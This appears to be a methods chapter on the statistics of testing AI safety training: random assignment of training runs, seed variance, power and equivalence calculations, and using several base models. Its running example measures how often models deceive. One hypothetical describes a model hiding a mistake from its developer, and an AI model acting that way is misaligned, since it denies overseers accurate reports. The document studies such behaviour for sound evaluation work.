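These trials can show how access to a model affects people, but not which part of its training is responsible. Suppose a company randomly gives 5,000 users the honesty-trained model and another 5,000 the sham-trained one, then counts how many in each group end up believing something false. The difference between the groups is a good estimate of how switching between those two models affects those users. But as a test of honesty training, the trial has only one run per arm, and adding more users or prompts doesn't change that. To test the training method, the company would have to train several models in each arm, randomly assign users across all of them, and analyse one average per model.

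Studies that randomise people also face practical problems. Paskov and colleagues report that developers may update a model during a study, and that people in the control group can easily use AI anyway. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version and choosing the unit of randomisation to suit how participants affect each other, which might mean assigning whole classes instead of individual students. A developer comparing training runs has less trouble with these problems, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change and a control run gets no honesty data unless the developer supplies it.

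### When a coin flip adds something

Random assignment of runs is sometimes redundant. Suppose eight runs will start from the same checkpoint, with the same code on the same hardware, and the team draws a new random seed for each. Nothing distinguishes the runs in advance, so the team can give honesty training to the first four and the two arms will still be exchangeable, because the seeds are already random. This doesn't apply to a seed that the team used while developing the method, since the team may have kept whichever version happened to work with that seed.

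Random assignment matters when the runs already differ, for example because they start from different checkpoints, take place on different machines or dates, or use different code versions or portions of the data. It also matters when someone could choose which run gets which treatment, perhaps by reserving the newer machines for the treated runs because those runs seem more important.

Differences can also arise after the experiment has started. Hurlbert imagines a test of the pesticide DDT on plankton in which all the treated aquaria stand at one end of a bench. Somebody leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the controls, and the researcher concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis. On a computing cluster, the equivalent might be a software update installed after the control runs finish and before the treated runs begin. If the team had run the two arms in a mixed, random order,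 the update would mostly have added noise to both.

Random assignment can be useful even to researchers who didn't carry it out. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, tested whether the maps that supposedly explain an image classifier's decisions track those decisions. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small networks, whose makers had drawn each network's settings "independently at random" from fixed ranges. They regarded hyperparameters, such as the choice of optimiser, as treatments in the potential-outcomes sense. The predictions had less influence on the explanations in the best networks than in weaker ones.

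Karimi and colleagues call their work an observational study and assume that no hidden factor influenced both the settings and the outcomes. This seems overcautious because, as they note, random assignment makes the groups exchangeable, and it does so no matter who assigns the settings. A more serious limitation is that every network in the collection used the same seed, so the results can't show how much the effect of a setting varies from seed to seed.

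### An assignment procedure

For a test of a safety training method, the whole procedure can be short:

1. List every planned run before any of them starts, with its base model, seed, machine, code version and start date.
2. Group the runs into blocks that share something likely to affect the outcome, such as the base model or the type of GPU.
3. Draw lots within each block to decide which runs get the treatment, and draw the order of the runs too. Save the script and its output with a timestamp.
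4. Write down which events will exclude a run, and what score a run will get if it produces no usable model.
5. Train the models, score them all in the same way, and reduce each run to one number.
6. Compare the runs according to the arm that the draw gave them, including the runs that went wrong.

Blocking prevents chance imbalances between the arms in known factors such as hardware. Suppose four of eight runs use old GPUs and four use new ones, and the new GPUs raise measured deception by 6 points. If the team picks any four of the eight runs at random for treatment, there is a 46% chance that one arm gets three of the new GPUs and the other gets one, which shifts the estimated effect by 3 points, and a 3% chance that one arm gets all four, which shifts it by 6. Blocking by GPU type, with two runs of each type randomly assigned to treatment, removes this imbalance. Krishnamachari recommends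 blocking by machine, day or data split and running both conditions in random order within every block.

*ERRAND* (2026), an experiment on how AI agents maintain their memory, follows much of this procedure. Its plan fixes the number of seeds in advance. For each seed, both arms run on the same machine, and different seeds use different servers. Every run starts by recording a fingerprint of its tools, settings and seed, and only runs with matching fingerprints are compared. This is a good exclusion rule because it depends on facts recorded before anyone knows the result.

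Exclusions that depend on how the training went are more dangerous. Suppose four honesty-trained models deceive at rates of 18%, 19%, 21% and 34%, and the last one's training became unstable partway through. The controls average 30%. The estimated effect is −10.7 points without the unstable run and −7 with it. If honesty training sometimes makes runs unstable, anyone who adopts it will get unstable runs too, so −7 is the better estimate. Medical researchers call this principle intention to treat. If a power cut interrupts a run, the team can resume from the last checkpoint, because the interruption has nothing to do with the treatment, provided the team would do the same in either arm.

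A random draw can also put all the runs of one arm before all the runs of the other. The chance of this is 10% with three runs per arm and 3% with four. Statisticians have disagreed about how to handle such layouts. Fisher insisted on strict randomisation, because without it the exact rate of false positives is unknown. William Gosset, who published as "Student", preferred systematic layouts that kept the treatments well mixed. Hurlbert leans towards Gosset and would reject a badly mixed layout and draw again. A team can get both a well-mixed layout and a known false-positive rate by writing down in advance which layouts are acceptable, drawing one of them at random, and counting only those layouts when it calculates the p-value.

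### Pairs of runs from copied checkpoints

Training two copies of a checkpoint, one with the honesty data and one with the sham data, is a paired design, or blocking with blocks of two. If the pairs start from six different base models, comparing within each pair removes the differences between those models, which could be large. The copies are identical, so it doesn't matter which one gets the honesty data, but a coin flip should still decide which treatment runs first or which machine each one uses.

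If all the pairs start from one checkpoint, the two runs in a pair have nothing in common that other runs lack, except a seed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* derives how much a shared seed helps. For n pairs,

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) Cov(Y(1), Y(0))

so pairing helps only if a seed that gives a high outcome in one arm tends to do so in the other. If both arms have standard deviation σ and the correlation within pairs is ρ, the standard error of the estimated effect is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). With six pairs and a σ of 4 points, that is 2.3 points for a correlation of 0, 1.6 for 0.5, and 0.7 for 0.9.

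In that experiment's simulated economy, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across 22 seeds. When the simulated government's goal was both growth and equality, adding a basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the analysis used the pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when it ignored the pairing. Pairing probably helped because the seed largely determined which of a few tax policies the government settled on, and adding the basic income had little effect on that choice.

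We have less reason to expect this in a language model, because the training data differ between the arms. If the treated dataset has 10,000 examples and the control dataset 9,800, the same seed will shuffle them into unrelated orders. In reinforcement learning, the same random number can select different words in the two runs because the models give those words different probabilities, and the answers diverge from there. Ferrer and colleagues warn that one seed can have very different effects under different methods, so a difference could still be due to luck even when the seed is fixed.

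The developer can preserve more of the shared randomness by writing one sham example for each honesty example, putting it in the same position, and using separate random number generators for data order and for sampling. However, a paired analysis has fewer numbers from which to estimate the noise. With six pairs, a standard 95% interval therefore multiplies the standard error by 2.57, compared with 2.23 for two independent groups of six. Pairing by seed narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired results is above roughly 0.25, and it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is negative.

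### The randomisation test

Random assignment also lets the team calculate a p-value without assuming anything about how seeds behave. The null hypothesis is that the treatment made no difference to any run, so Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) for every i. Under this hypothesis, each run would have ended at the same deception rate in the other arm, so the team knows what it would have observed under every other possible assignment. The p-value is the proportion of possible assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed difference.

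Suppose the team randomly assigns four of eight runs to honesty training, and they end at 15%, 19%, 22% and 26%. The controls end at 25%, 27%, 31% and 34%. The averages are 20.5% and 29.25%, a difference of −8.75 points. There are 70 ways to choose four runs from eight, as with the cups in Fisher's tea experiment. Only one other choice would have given a lower treated average, the one that swaps the 26% run for the 25% run. Two choices therefore give a difference at least this large in this direction, and by symmetry two do in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

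If the 25% and 26% runs had been the other way round, every treated run would have beaten every control, and the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029. No result from this design can give a smaller one. Each design has such a limit:

| Design | Possible draws | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One run per arm | 2 | 1.00 |
| Two runs per arm | 6 | 0.33 |
| Three runs per arm | 20 | 0.10 |
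| Four runs per arm | 70 | 0.029 |
| Five pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| Six pairs | 64 | 0.031 |

When runs are paired, a coin flip decides which run in each pair gets the treatment, so six pairs allow 2⁶ = 64 draws. To get a p-value below 0.05 from this test, a team therefore needs at least four runs per arm without pairing, or six pairs, however large the effect. Hurlbert gives the same minimums for the common rank-based tests, and suggests that applying the unpaired test to paired data would probably do no harm in practice. However, the unpaired test counts draws that are impossible when runs are paired.

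A small p-value from this test is evidence that the treatment affected at least some of the runs. It isn't direct evidence that the *average* effect differs from zero, because the null hypothesis would also be false if honesty training improved half of the runs and harmed the other half equally. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the team should also report the estimated effect and its uncertainty.

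An ordinary t-test can give smaller p-values with fewer runs. With three runs per arm, a difference of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4 within each arm, it gives about 0.04, while the randomisation test can't go below 0.10. The smaller p-value depends on the assumption that the rates follow a bell curve across seeds, and six runs are too few to check that.

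## How much seeds matter and how many runs to train

The number of runs a test needs depends on how much results vary between runs of the same recipe. In the honesty example, the scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 4 points. In published experiments, this figure ranges from a fraction of a point to almost 50, depending on the training method, the model and the behaviour measured.

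### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the starting weights in fine-tuning come from the base model, but fine-tuning often adds a few new ones that begin at random values. These are commonly in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The order of the training examples is also random. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it samples itself, so chance differences early in the run change what it learns from later. Differences in these sampled answers alone caused the wide spread between Feng and colleagues' ten continued runs.

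Hardware adds randomness that the seed doesn't control. A GPU may sum the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and thousands of training steps can magnify the difference. Testing adds more randomness, because the finished model usually samples its answers and the model that grades them may be inconsistent.

| Source of randomness | What averages it out |
|---|---|
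| Starting values of new weights | More training runs |
| Order of the training examples | More training runs |
| Answers sampled during reinforcement learning | More training runs |
| Hardware rounding during training | More training runs |
| Choice of test prompts | More prompts |
| Answers sampled during the test | More answers from each finished model |

People often confuse the last row with the others because "seed" can also mean the number that fixes how a finished model samples its answers. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models on 876 harmful requests under 20 sampling settings, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the settings. Even at temperature 0, where the model always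 picks the most probable word, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed because of hardware rounding and an inconsistent judge.

Larsen didn't retrain any model, so these figures don't show how a second training run would have turned out. The variation they measure also affects a model's overall score less than they might suggest. If a quarter of the 876 verdicts were coin flips and the rest never changed, the overall compliance rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Training seeds can matter much more than sampling seeds. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares them for an image generator, using 25 training seeds and ten sampling seeds for each, and finds that the training seed had 3.2 times as large an effect on the quality score.

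Training seeds also control different things in different experiments. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the post-training seed set only the order of the examples. It explained less of the variation in how often models failed to refuse than the pretraining data or the base model did. In other experiments, the seed also sets an adapter's starting weights. A standard deviation from another paper may therefore leave out a source of variation that matters in a new experiment.

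*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) separated several sources of variation in fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites. On three tasks, it combined different draws of the training data with different seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in success rates, and repeating the evaluation added almost nothing. The rest came from the choice of training data and from differences between runs with identical settings. On the hardest task, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance, so changing only the seed would have missed nearly half of it.

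A developer who wants to know how well a method will work next time can start each run afresh and let everything vary that would vary for someone adopting the method. The spread between finished runs then includes all these sources of variation, so the developer doesn't have to separate them.

### How much results differ between seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On an ordinary test, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also tested the models on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first (if a doctor visits a lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visits the doctor). On these, accuracy ranged from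 0% to 66.2%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

The spread is smaller in some safety tests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, as in the honesty example. Some of that variation comes from sampling the answers.

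Every model in that experiment became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning, so one seed would have been enough to find the direction of that effect, but not of smaller ones. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

Schreiber and Goldstein found two open models that showed emergent misalignment on both seeds and three that showed it on only one. These results are good evidence that a single seed can misclassify a model, but two seeds are too few to say which models are truly inconsistent. For Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three inconsistent models, the gap between the versions trained on insecure and secure code was 0.99 points on a ten-point alignment scale with the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the second,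 which was. Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistent models, had gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. Its gap of 1.02 counted as emergent misalignment and Llama's 0.99 did not, although the two are practically the same.

In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to play Connect Four with and without an extra reward for individual moves. In their first three pairs of runs, the extra reward lowered the win rate by 5.6 points on average, but the entire difference came from one seed. They then trained seven more pairs, and the effect ranged from −17.22 to +16.67 points and averaged −0.24, with two positive results, two negative ones and three ties. A single pair could therefore have shown a large benefit or a large harm, depending on the seed.

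Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in benchmark accuracy between training datasets. Then they trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. One was about selecting the best-structured reasoning examples; training on these turned out to give a score only half a point higher than training on examples picked at random.

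Some of what they measured barely varied with the seed. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of refusal training on Qwen3-8B and reports differences of up to 2.3 points in unsafe answers but up to 8 points in refusals of harmless requests. A team therefore needs a standard deviation for the specific behaviour it plans to measure, because the deception rate can vary between seeds even when a benchmark score is stable.

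### Why unfamiliar situations can vary more

Every successful training run produces a model that does well on the training examples and on similar test questions. Many different settings of the weights can achieve this, but they may give different answers in situations that the training data didn't cover. Small random differences in data order or starting weights can decide which setting a run reaches. McCoy and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results. In their training data, a sentence usually followed from another that contained the same words. A model that relied on this pattern could do nearly as well on the ordinary test as one that had learned some grammar, but it would fail when subject and object swapped places.

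The same could happen with honesty training. Suppose the training examples are all about customer service, and the test includes a situation where the model could hide a mistake from its developer. One run might produce a model that is honest in general, and another a model that is honest only with customers. Both models would score the same on customer-service questions. Safety tests often cover situations that are rare or absent in training, so their results may be especially sensitive to the seed.

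This doesn't apply to all unfamiliar situations. McCoy and colleagues divided their grammar test into six main categories, and accuracy was reasonably consistent in five. In some of these, all 100 models were almost always right, and in others almost always wrong, which leaves little room for variation. The Greek models partly fit the explanation. The language of their reasoning, which training taught directly, was stable, but their accuracy on a separate benchmark was not. However, Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that a rate close to 100% can't vary much anyway.

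Some evidence also counts against this explanation of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search for fine-tuned models that learned the narrow harmful task equally well but stayed better aligned in general. The search tried different learning schedules for one dataset and found no strong examples. It was limited and did not cover many seeds, but it suggests that training sometimes leaves less freedom than the explanation implies. Nobody can reliably predict the spread across runs from theory, so a team has to measure it.

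### How many runs to train

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, Δ the smallest effect that the team wants to detect, and n the number of runs in each arm. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, the result is significant if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get a significant result in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

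n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

The 80% is called the power of the test. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the formula gives 15.7 × 16/100 = 2.5 runs per arm for an effect of 10 points. Halving the effect to 5 points quadruples the number of runs per arm, to 15.7 × 16/25 = 10.05.

These figures are slightly too low because the formula assumes that σ is already known. In practice, the team estimates σ from the same few runs, and a t-test uses a higher threshold to allow for this. Adding one run per arm before rounding up is usually enough to correct the figures. The exact calculation gives 4 runs per arm for a 10-point effect and 12 for a 5-point effect. With fewer runs, the t-test's chance of detecting a 10-point effect falls quickly, from 84% with four runs per arm to 64% with three and 30% with two.

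Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation for 90% power, which replaces 15.7 with about 21. They would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

More prompts reduce only part of the noise. If each model gets m randomly chosen prompts and v is the variance of a single answer, the variance of the difference between the two arms is

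2(σ² + v/m)/n

As m grows, the second term disappears, but 2σ²/n remains. With two runs per arm, the standard error can't fall below 4 points however many prompts the team uses. The effect on the number of runs for 80% power is as follows:

| Prompts per model | Runs per arm for a 10-point effect | Runs per arm for a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 36 |
| 500 | 5 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 12 |
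| 50,000 | 4 | 12 |

Going from 50 prompts to 500 saves many runs. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 saves none.

All models usually answer the same prompts, which changes the calculation a little. An unusually hard set of prompts then raises every run's score, and much of that error cancels when the team compares the arms. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that with shared prompts the team should use the observed variance between the runs' scores and not add a separate term for the prompts. In one of their examples, on classifying film reviews, adding the term would raise the requirement from 5 runs per arm to 20. The table is therefore somewhat pessimistic for small test sets if every model gets the same prompts.

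Measurements within a single run are a poor basis for estimating the spread between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for quantities such as generation speed, where repeated measurements can show how precise the figure is, but not for a two-point accuracy gain from training.

### Showing that a method makes no meaningful difference

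Sometimes a team wants to show that two methods work equally well, for example that cheaper honesty data are as good as the original. A non-significant difference doesn't show this. With two runs per arm, the test would find no significant difference 70% of the time even if the methods differed by 10 points.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as some margin δ in either direction. The team first sets δ, which should be the smallest difference that would change its decision. It then tests separately whether it can reject a difference of −δ or lower and a difference of δ or higher. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it concludes that the true difference lies within the margin. This procedure, known as two one-sided tests, gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The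 interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

Suppose the team trains 12 models on the cheaper honesty data and 12 on the original, with a margin of 5 points. The standard error is 4√(2/12) = 1.6 points, and the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either way. If the team observes 0.8 points more deception with the cheaper data, the interval runs from −2.0 to 3.6, and the team can call the datasets equivalent within its margin. If it observes 3 points more, the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8. Here the two-sided test at the 5% level finds no significant difference, but the equivalence test also fails because the true difference could be more than 5 points, so the experiment is inconclusive.

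A difference can also be real but unimportant. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for a language task using 25 pairs of models. One setting was more accurate by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The whole interval is clearly above zero and well inside a margin of one point.

If the two methods are truly identical, the number of runs per arm for 80% power is about

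n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² σ²/δ² ≈ 17.1 σ²/δ²

If σ is 4 points and the margin is 5 points, this gives 11 runs per arm, or 12 after the small-sample correction. A margin of 2.5 points requires 45 per arm.

Knopov and Shvai developed this calculation after an earlier experiment by Knopov gave an inconclusive result. That experiment compared two ways of training an image classifier, with two runs each, and measured how well the classifier could tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods averaged 0.7022 and 0.7079. The difference was smaller than the margin of 0.01, but its 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, which extends past the margin in both directions.

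The experiment had almost no chance of certifying that the methods were equivalent. In simulations with the same spread between runs, two runs per method did so only about 3% of the time, even when the methods were identical. Reaching 80% would take about 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were as large as the observed one. Knopov and Shvai treat 12 as a rough guide, because four runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. The data are compatible with needing anywhere from 4 runs to several thousand.

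Real models showed a similar pattern. Ten pairs of small image classifiers were enough to certify that two optimisers performed equally well within the same margin. With only two of the ten pairs, the test succeeded for 4% of the possible choices. Claims that a safety method "doesn't reduce capability" often rest on one or two runs per arm, which is usually too few to show equivalence even if it is true.

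### Estimating the spread with a pilot

All of these calculations need a value for σ. If nobody has measured it for a similar recipe and behaviour, the team can estimate it from pilot runs, but two or three are too few. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, and the 95% interval for the true value was 2.3 to 27.7. With five runs in each of two arms, the interval extends from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate.

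The pilot should include treated runs, because a new training method can change the spread of results as well as the average. *Below the Noise Floor* (Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque, 2026) reports an experiment on teaching a small model to choose the right software function. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.1 points when the training added a standard form of distillation, which trains the model to imitate a larger one. If the arms have different standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the number of runs needed per arm to detect a difference of Δ becomes 7.85(σ₁² + σ₂²)/Δ².

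Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tested the approach on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in seed. They drew five pilot runs per arm, calculated how many runs an equivalence test would need for 80% power, and then drew that many new ones. The test succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time. The calculation gave too few runs for about two-thirds of the pilots, partly because small samples tend to underestimate the spread and often missed the rare bad seeds.

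Using the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance, instead of the pilot's estimate itself, largely solved the problem. The success rate rose to between 78% and 80%, and the total number of runs was about one and a half times as large. For a pilot with five runs in each arm, the upper end of the interval is 1.74 times the estimated variance.

Suppose a pilot of the honesty experiment gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points, when the true value is 4. To detect a 5-point effect, the team needs 12 runs per arm. The formula with the small-sample correction gives 9 if the team uses the pilot's standard deviation, and 14 if it uses the cautious estimate. The target effect should still be the smallest one that matters to the team, not the difference found in the pilot, which is far too noisy.

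The simplest approach is to use the pilot runs for planning and leave them out of the final comparison. If the team includes them, it will have chosen the number of runs using some of the same data it analyses, and the usual error rates may no longer hold. The pilot can also reveal crashes, faulty scoring and runs that behave very differently from the rest.

### When some runs fail

The average and standard deviation are poor summaries when the runs fall into two groups. Sumit and colleagues trained the model with standard distillation from five seeds, and it chose the right function 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0% of the time. Two of these runs did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, which averaged 82.6%, and two failed badly. Another variant averaged 85% on two seeds but scored 0.9% on a third, because the model wrote out its reasoning and then stopped before naming a function.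 No two seeds ranked the methods in the same order.

Sahu and Pandey found something similar when they taught their agent to click on a search filter that it wrongly treated as already on. Five runs learned to do so in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases. The average is 53%, but no run was close to that. They also ran one training recipe ten times on their hardest task and estimated that a run had about a 30% chance of ending up in the failing group. A statistical test for whether the runs formed two groups gave a p-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a clean split.

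Honesty training could have the same problem. For example, six of eight treated runs might end at a deception rate of 12% and the other two at 44%. The average would be 20%, compared with 30% in the control arm, so training would reduce deception by 10 percentage points on average. But a developer who trains one model would get either a reduction of 18 points or an increase of 14. A team with only one treated run would probably see the good outcome and never learn about the other.

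*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests analysing the probability that a run succeeds separately from the performance of the successful runs. In this example, the team would report that two of eight runs failed and that the others averaged 12%. It should also show every run's score, because the line between success and failure is often a judgement call. The failure rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 65%. Even if none of eight control runs had failed, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.47, so the team couldn't conclude that honesty training causes failures.

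The 12% figure is useful to a developer who will test each finished model and retrain if it fails. But it doesn't measure the effect of the training method, which the team should still estimate from all eight runs, including the failures.

Rare failures are a particular concern for equivalence tests. Knopov and Shvai warn that if a small fraction of runs fails outright, five runs per method will often include no failures, and the methods may then pass the test even though they differ by more than the margin. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, there is a 59% chance that five runs all succeed and a 35% chance that ten do. The team would need to train 29 models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

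## When every run starts from the same pretrained model

Pretraining is expensive, so a team testing a safety method will usually start every run from the same base model. In the honesty example, a team that can afford 20 runs might copy one checkpoint 20 times, then give honesty training to ten copies and sham training to the other ten. Both arms start from identical weights, so differences between base models can't explain a difference in the results. This gives a clean estimate of the effect on that base model. But for a claim about what honesty training does to language models in general, the sample size is one, however many runs start from that model.

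Starting every run from the same pretrained model matters if the effect of training varies between base models. In the example, honesty training lowers deception by 10 points on average across base models, with a standard deviation of 6, so a base model on which it lowers deception by only 4 points is not unusual. A team that starts from that model will measure an effect of about 4 points, and extra runs from it will only make the team more certain of that figure.

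### The variance of a paired estimate

Suppose the team draws P base models at random from the population it wants to make a claim about, and trains F treated runs and F control runs on each. Let μ be the average effect over the population, and μ + bⱼ the effect on base model j. The variance of bⱼ is ω², the effect variance across base models, and σ² is the seed variance. The difference between the two arms on base model j is then

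Dⱼ = μ + bⱼ + (average seed noise in the treated runs) − (average seed noise in the control runs)

The base model's own tendency to deceive affects both arms equally, so it cancels out. Each average of seed noise has a variance of σ²/F, which makes the variance of Dⱼ equal to ω² + 2σ²/F. The team's estimate is the average of P such differences, so its variance is

ω²/P + 2σ²/(PF)

With ω = 6, σ = 4 and 20 runs in total, the choices look like this:

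| Base models | Runs per arm on each | Standard error for the base models used | Standard error for base models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 5 | 1.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

The second term of the formula is the same in every row because PF is always ten. The first term shrinks only when the team adds base models. With a single base model, the standard error for the general claim can't fall below 6 points, however many runs the team adds.

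The team can't detect this problem from its own data. When all 20 runs start from one checkpoint, runs within each arm differ only by seed, and the usual calculation gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The resulting 95% confidence interval extends about 3.8 points either way. This interval is valid for the effect on that base model, but it would contain the average effect across base models only about 45% of the time. If that average were zero and the effects on different base models had the same spread of 6 points, about 55% of teams would still get a significant result. Most of those teams would have found a real benefit or harm on their own base model, but the result would tell them little about the effect on other base models.

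With several base models, the team calculates one difference per base model and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √P. The resulting standard error includes both kinds of variance. However, with only five base models, the confidence interval is wide. It extends about 9 points either way in the example, so an estimate of −10 would have an interval from −19 to −1. With ten base models, it extends about 6 points either way.

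Education researchers face the same problem with schools, which correspond to base models here. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, describes the standard design in *10 Things to Know About Multisite or Block-Randomized Trials*. Researchers randomly assign participants to a programme or a control group within each of several sites. Raudenbush and Liu (2000) show in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* that such a trial can estimate both the average effect and how much the effect varies between sites. *How Much Do Effects Vary?* notes that the more the effect varies, the larger the trial has to be.

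The best number of runs per arm on each base model, F, depends on how much it costs to set up another base model. If that costs as much as k training runs, the variance for a given budget is smallest when F = (σ/ω)√k. In the example, k = 9 gives two runs per arm. If extra base models cost almost nothing, one run per arm on each is most efficient. But with two or more runs per arm, the team can also estimate σ², then subtract 2σ²/F from the variance of the differences to estimate how much the effect itself varies.

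Because of that variation, even if a developer knew that the average effect was exactly −10 points, the effect on a new base model could be quite different. If effects follow a bell curve, honesty training would fail to reduce deception by at least 4 points on about one base model in six, and would increase it on about one in 20. A developer deciding only whether to keep honesty training for its current base model should use that model for all its runs, but a developer that wants to reuse the method on next year's model needs evidence from several base models.

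### When each arm has its own base models

The formula assumes that both arms use the same base models. If they use different ones, the base models' own tendencies to deceive no longer cancel. Suppose that, without honesty training, deception rates vary between base models with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the effect of honesty training is unrelated to this starting level. The variance between base models is then 64 in the control arm and 64 + 36 = 100 in the treated arm. With P base models in each arm, the variance of the estimate is

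(64 + 100)/P + 2σ²/(PF)

With one base model per arm and ten runs on each, the standard error is 12.9 points, which is larger than the effect. Estimating it from the spread between runs would again give 1.8. Comparing one company's safety-trained model with another company's ordinary model has the same problem, and retraining both from more seeds doesn't fix it.

Using ten base models in each arm, with one run on each, reduces the standard error to 4.4 points. The paired design reduces it to 2.6 points with half as many base models and the same 20 runs. The unpaired design would need 19 base models in each arm to match a paired design that uses five base models with two runs per arm on each.

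Pairing is impossible if the safety method changes pretraining itself, for example by filtering the pretraining data, because the treated and control runs can't start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Each run then needs its own pretraining, and the team has to pay for enough runs to average out the chance differences between them.

### MultiBERTs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) worked out in *The MultiBERTs* how to run both kinds of comparison on real language models. Thousands of papers had reported on Google's BERT by then, but most published results on such models relied on a few released checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues distinguished the *artifact*, one particular checkpoint, from the *procedure* that produced it. An experiment on one checkpoint can't show whether a result holds for the procedure.

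They therefore pretrained BERT 25 times on the same books and Wikipedia text, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They released all 25 models so other researchers could test a method on many pretraining runs without paying for them.

They also developed a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for experiments that have several pretrained models and a limited test set. An ordinary bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. The Multi-Bootstrap draws from the pretraining seeds and the test examples separately:

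1. Score every model on every test example. If there are several fine-tuning runs for one pretrained model, average their scores.
2. Draw 25 seeds from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw as many test examples as the test set contains, also with replacement.
4. Average the scores of the drawn seeds on the drawn examples.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the results approximates the uncertainty of the original average.

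Each repetition uses the same examples for both arms and records the difference between the arms. The arms also share the same seeds in a paired design, but use separately drawn seeds in an unpaired one. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign.

In the third case, the baseline is a single published model. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating it as fixed and reporting where its score falls in the distribution of the other models' scores. This can't show how much the baseline would vary if somebody trained it again.

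The theory behind the Multi-Bootstrap assumes many seeds and many examples. With only five base models, resampling would give a standard error about 11% too small on average, and the interval would also have to be wider because five numbers give a poor estimate of the spread. A t-interval on the five differences is safer, although it treats the test examples as fixed.

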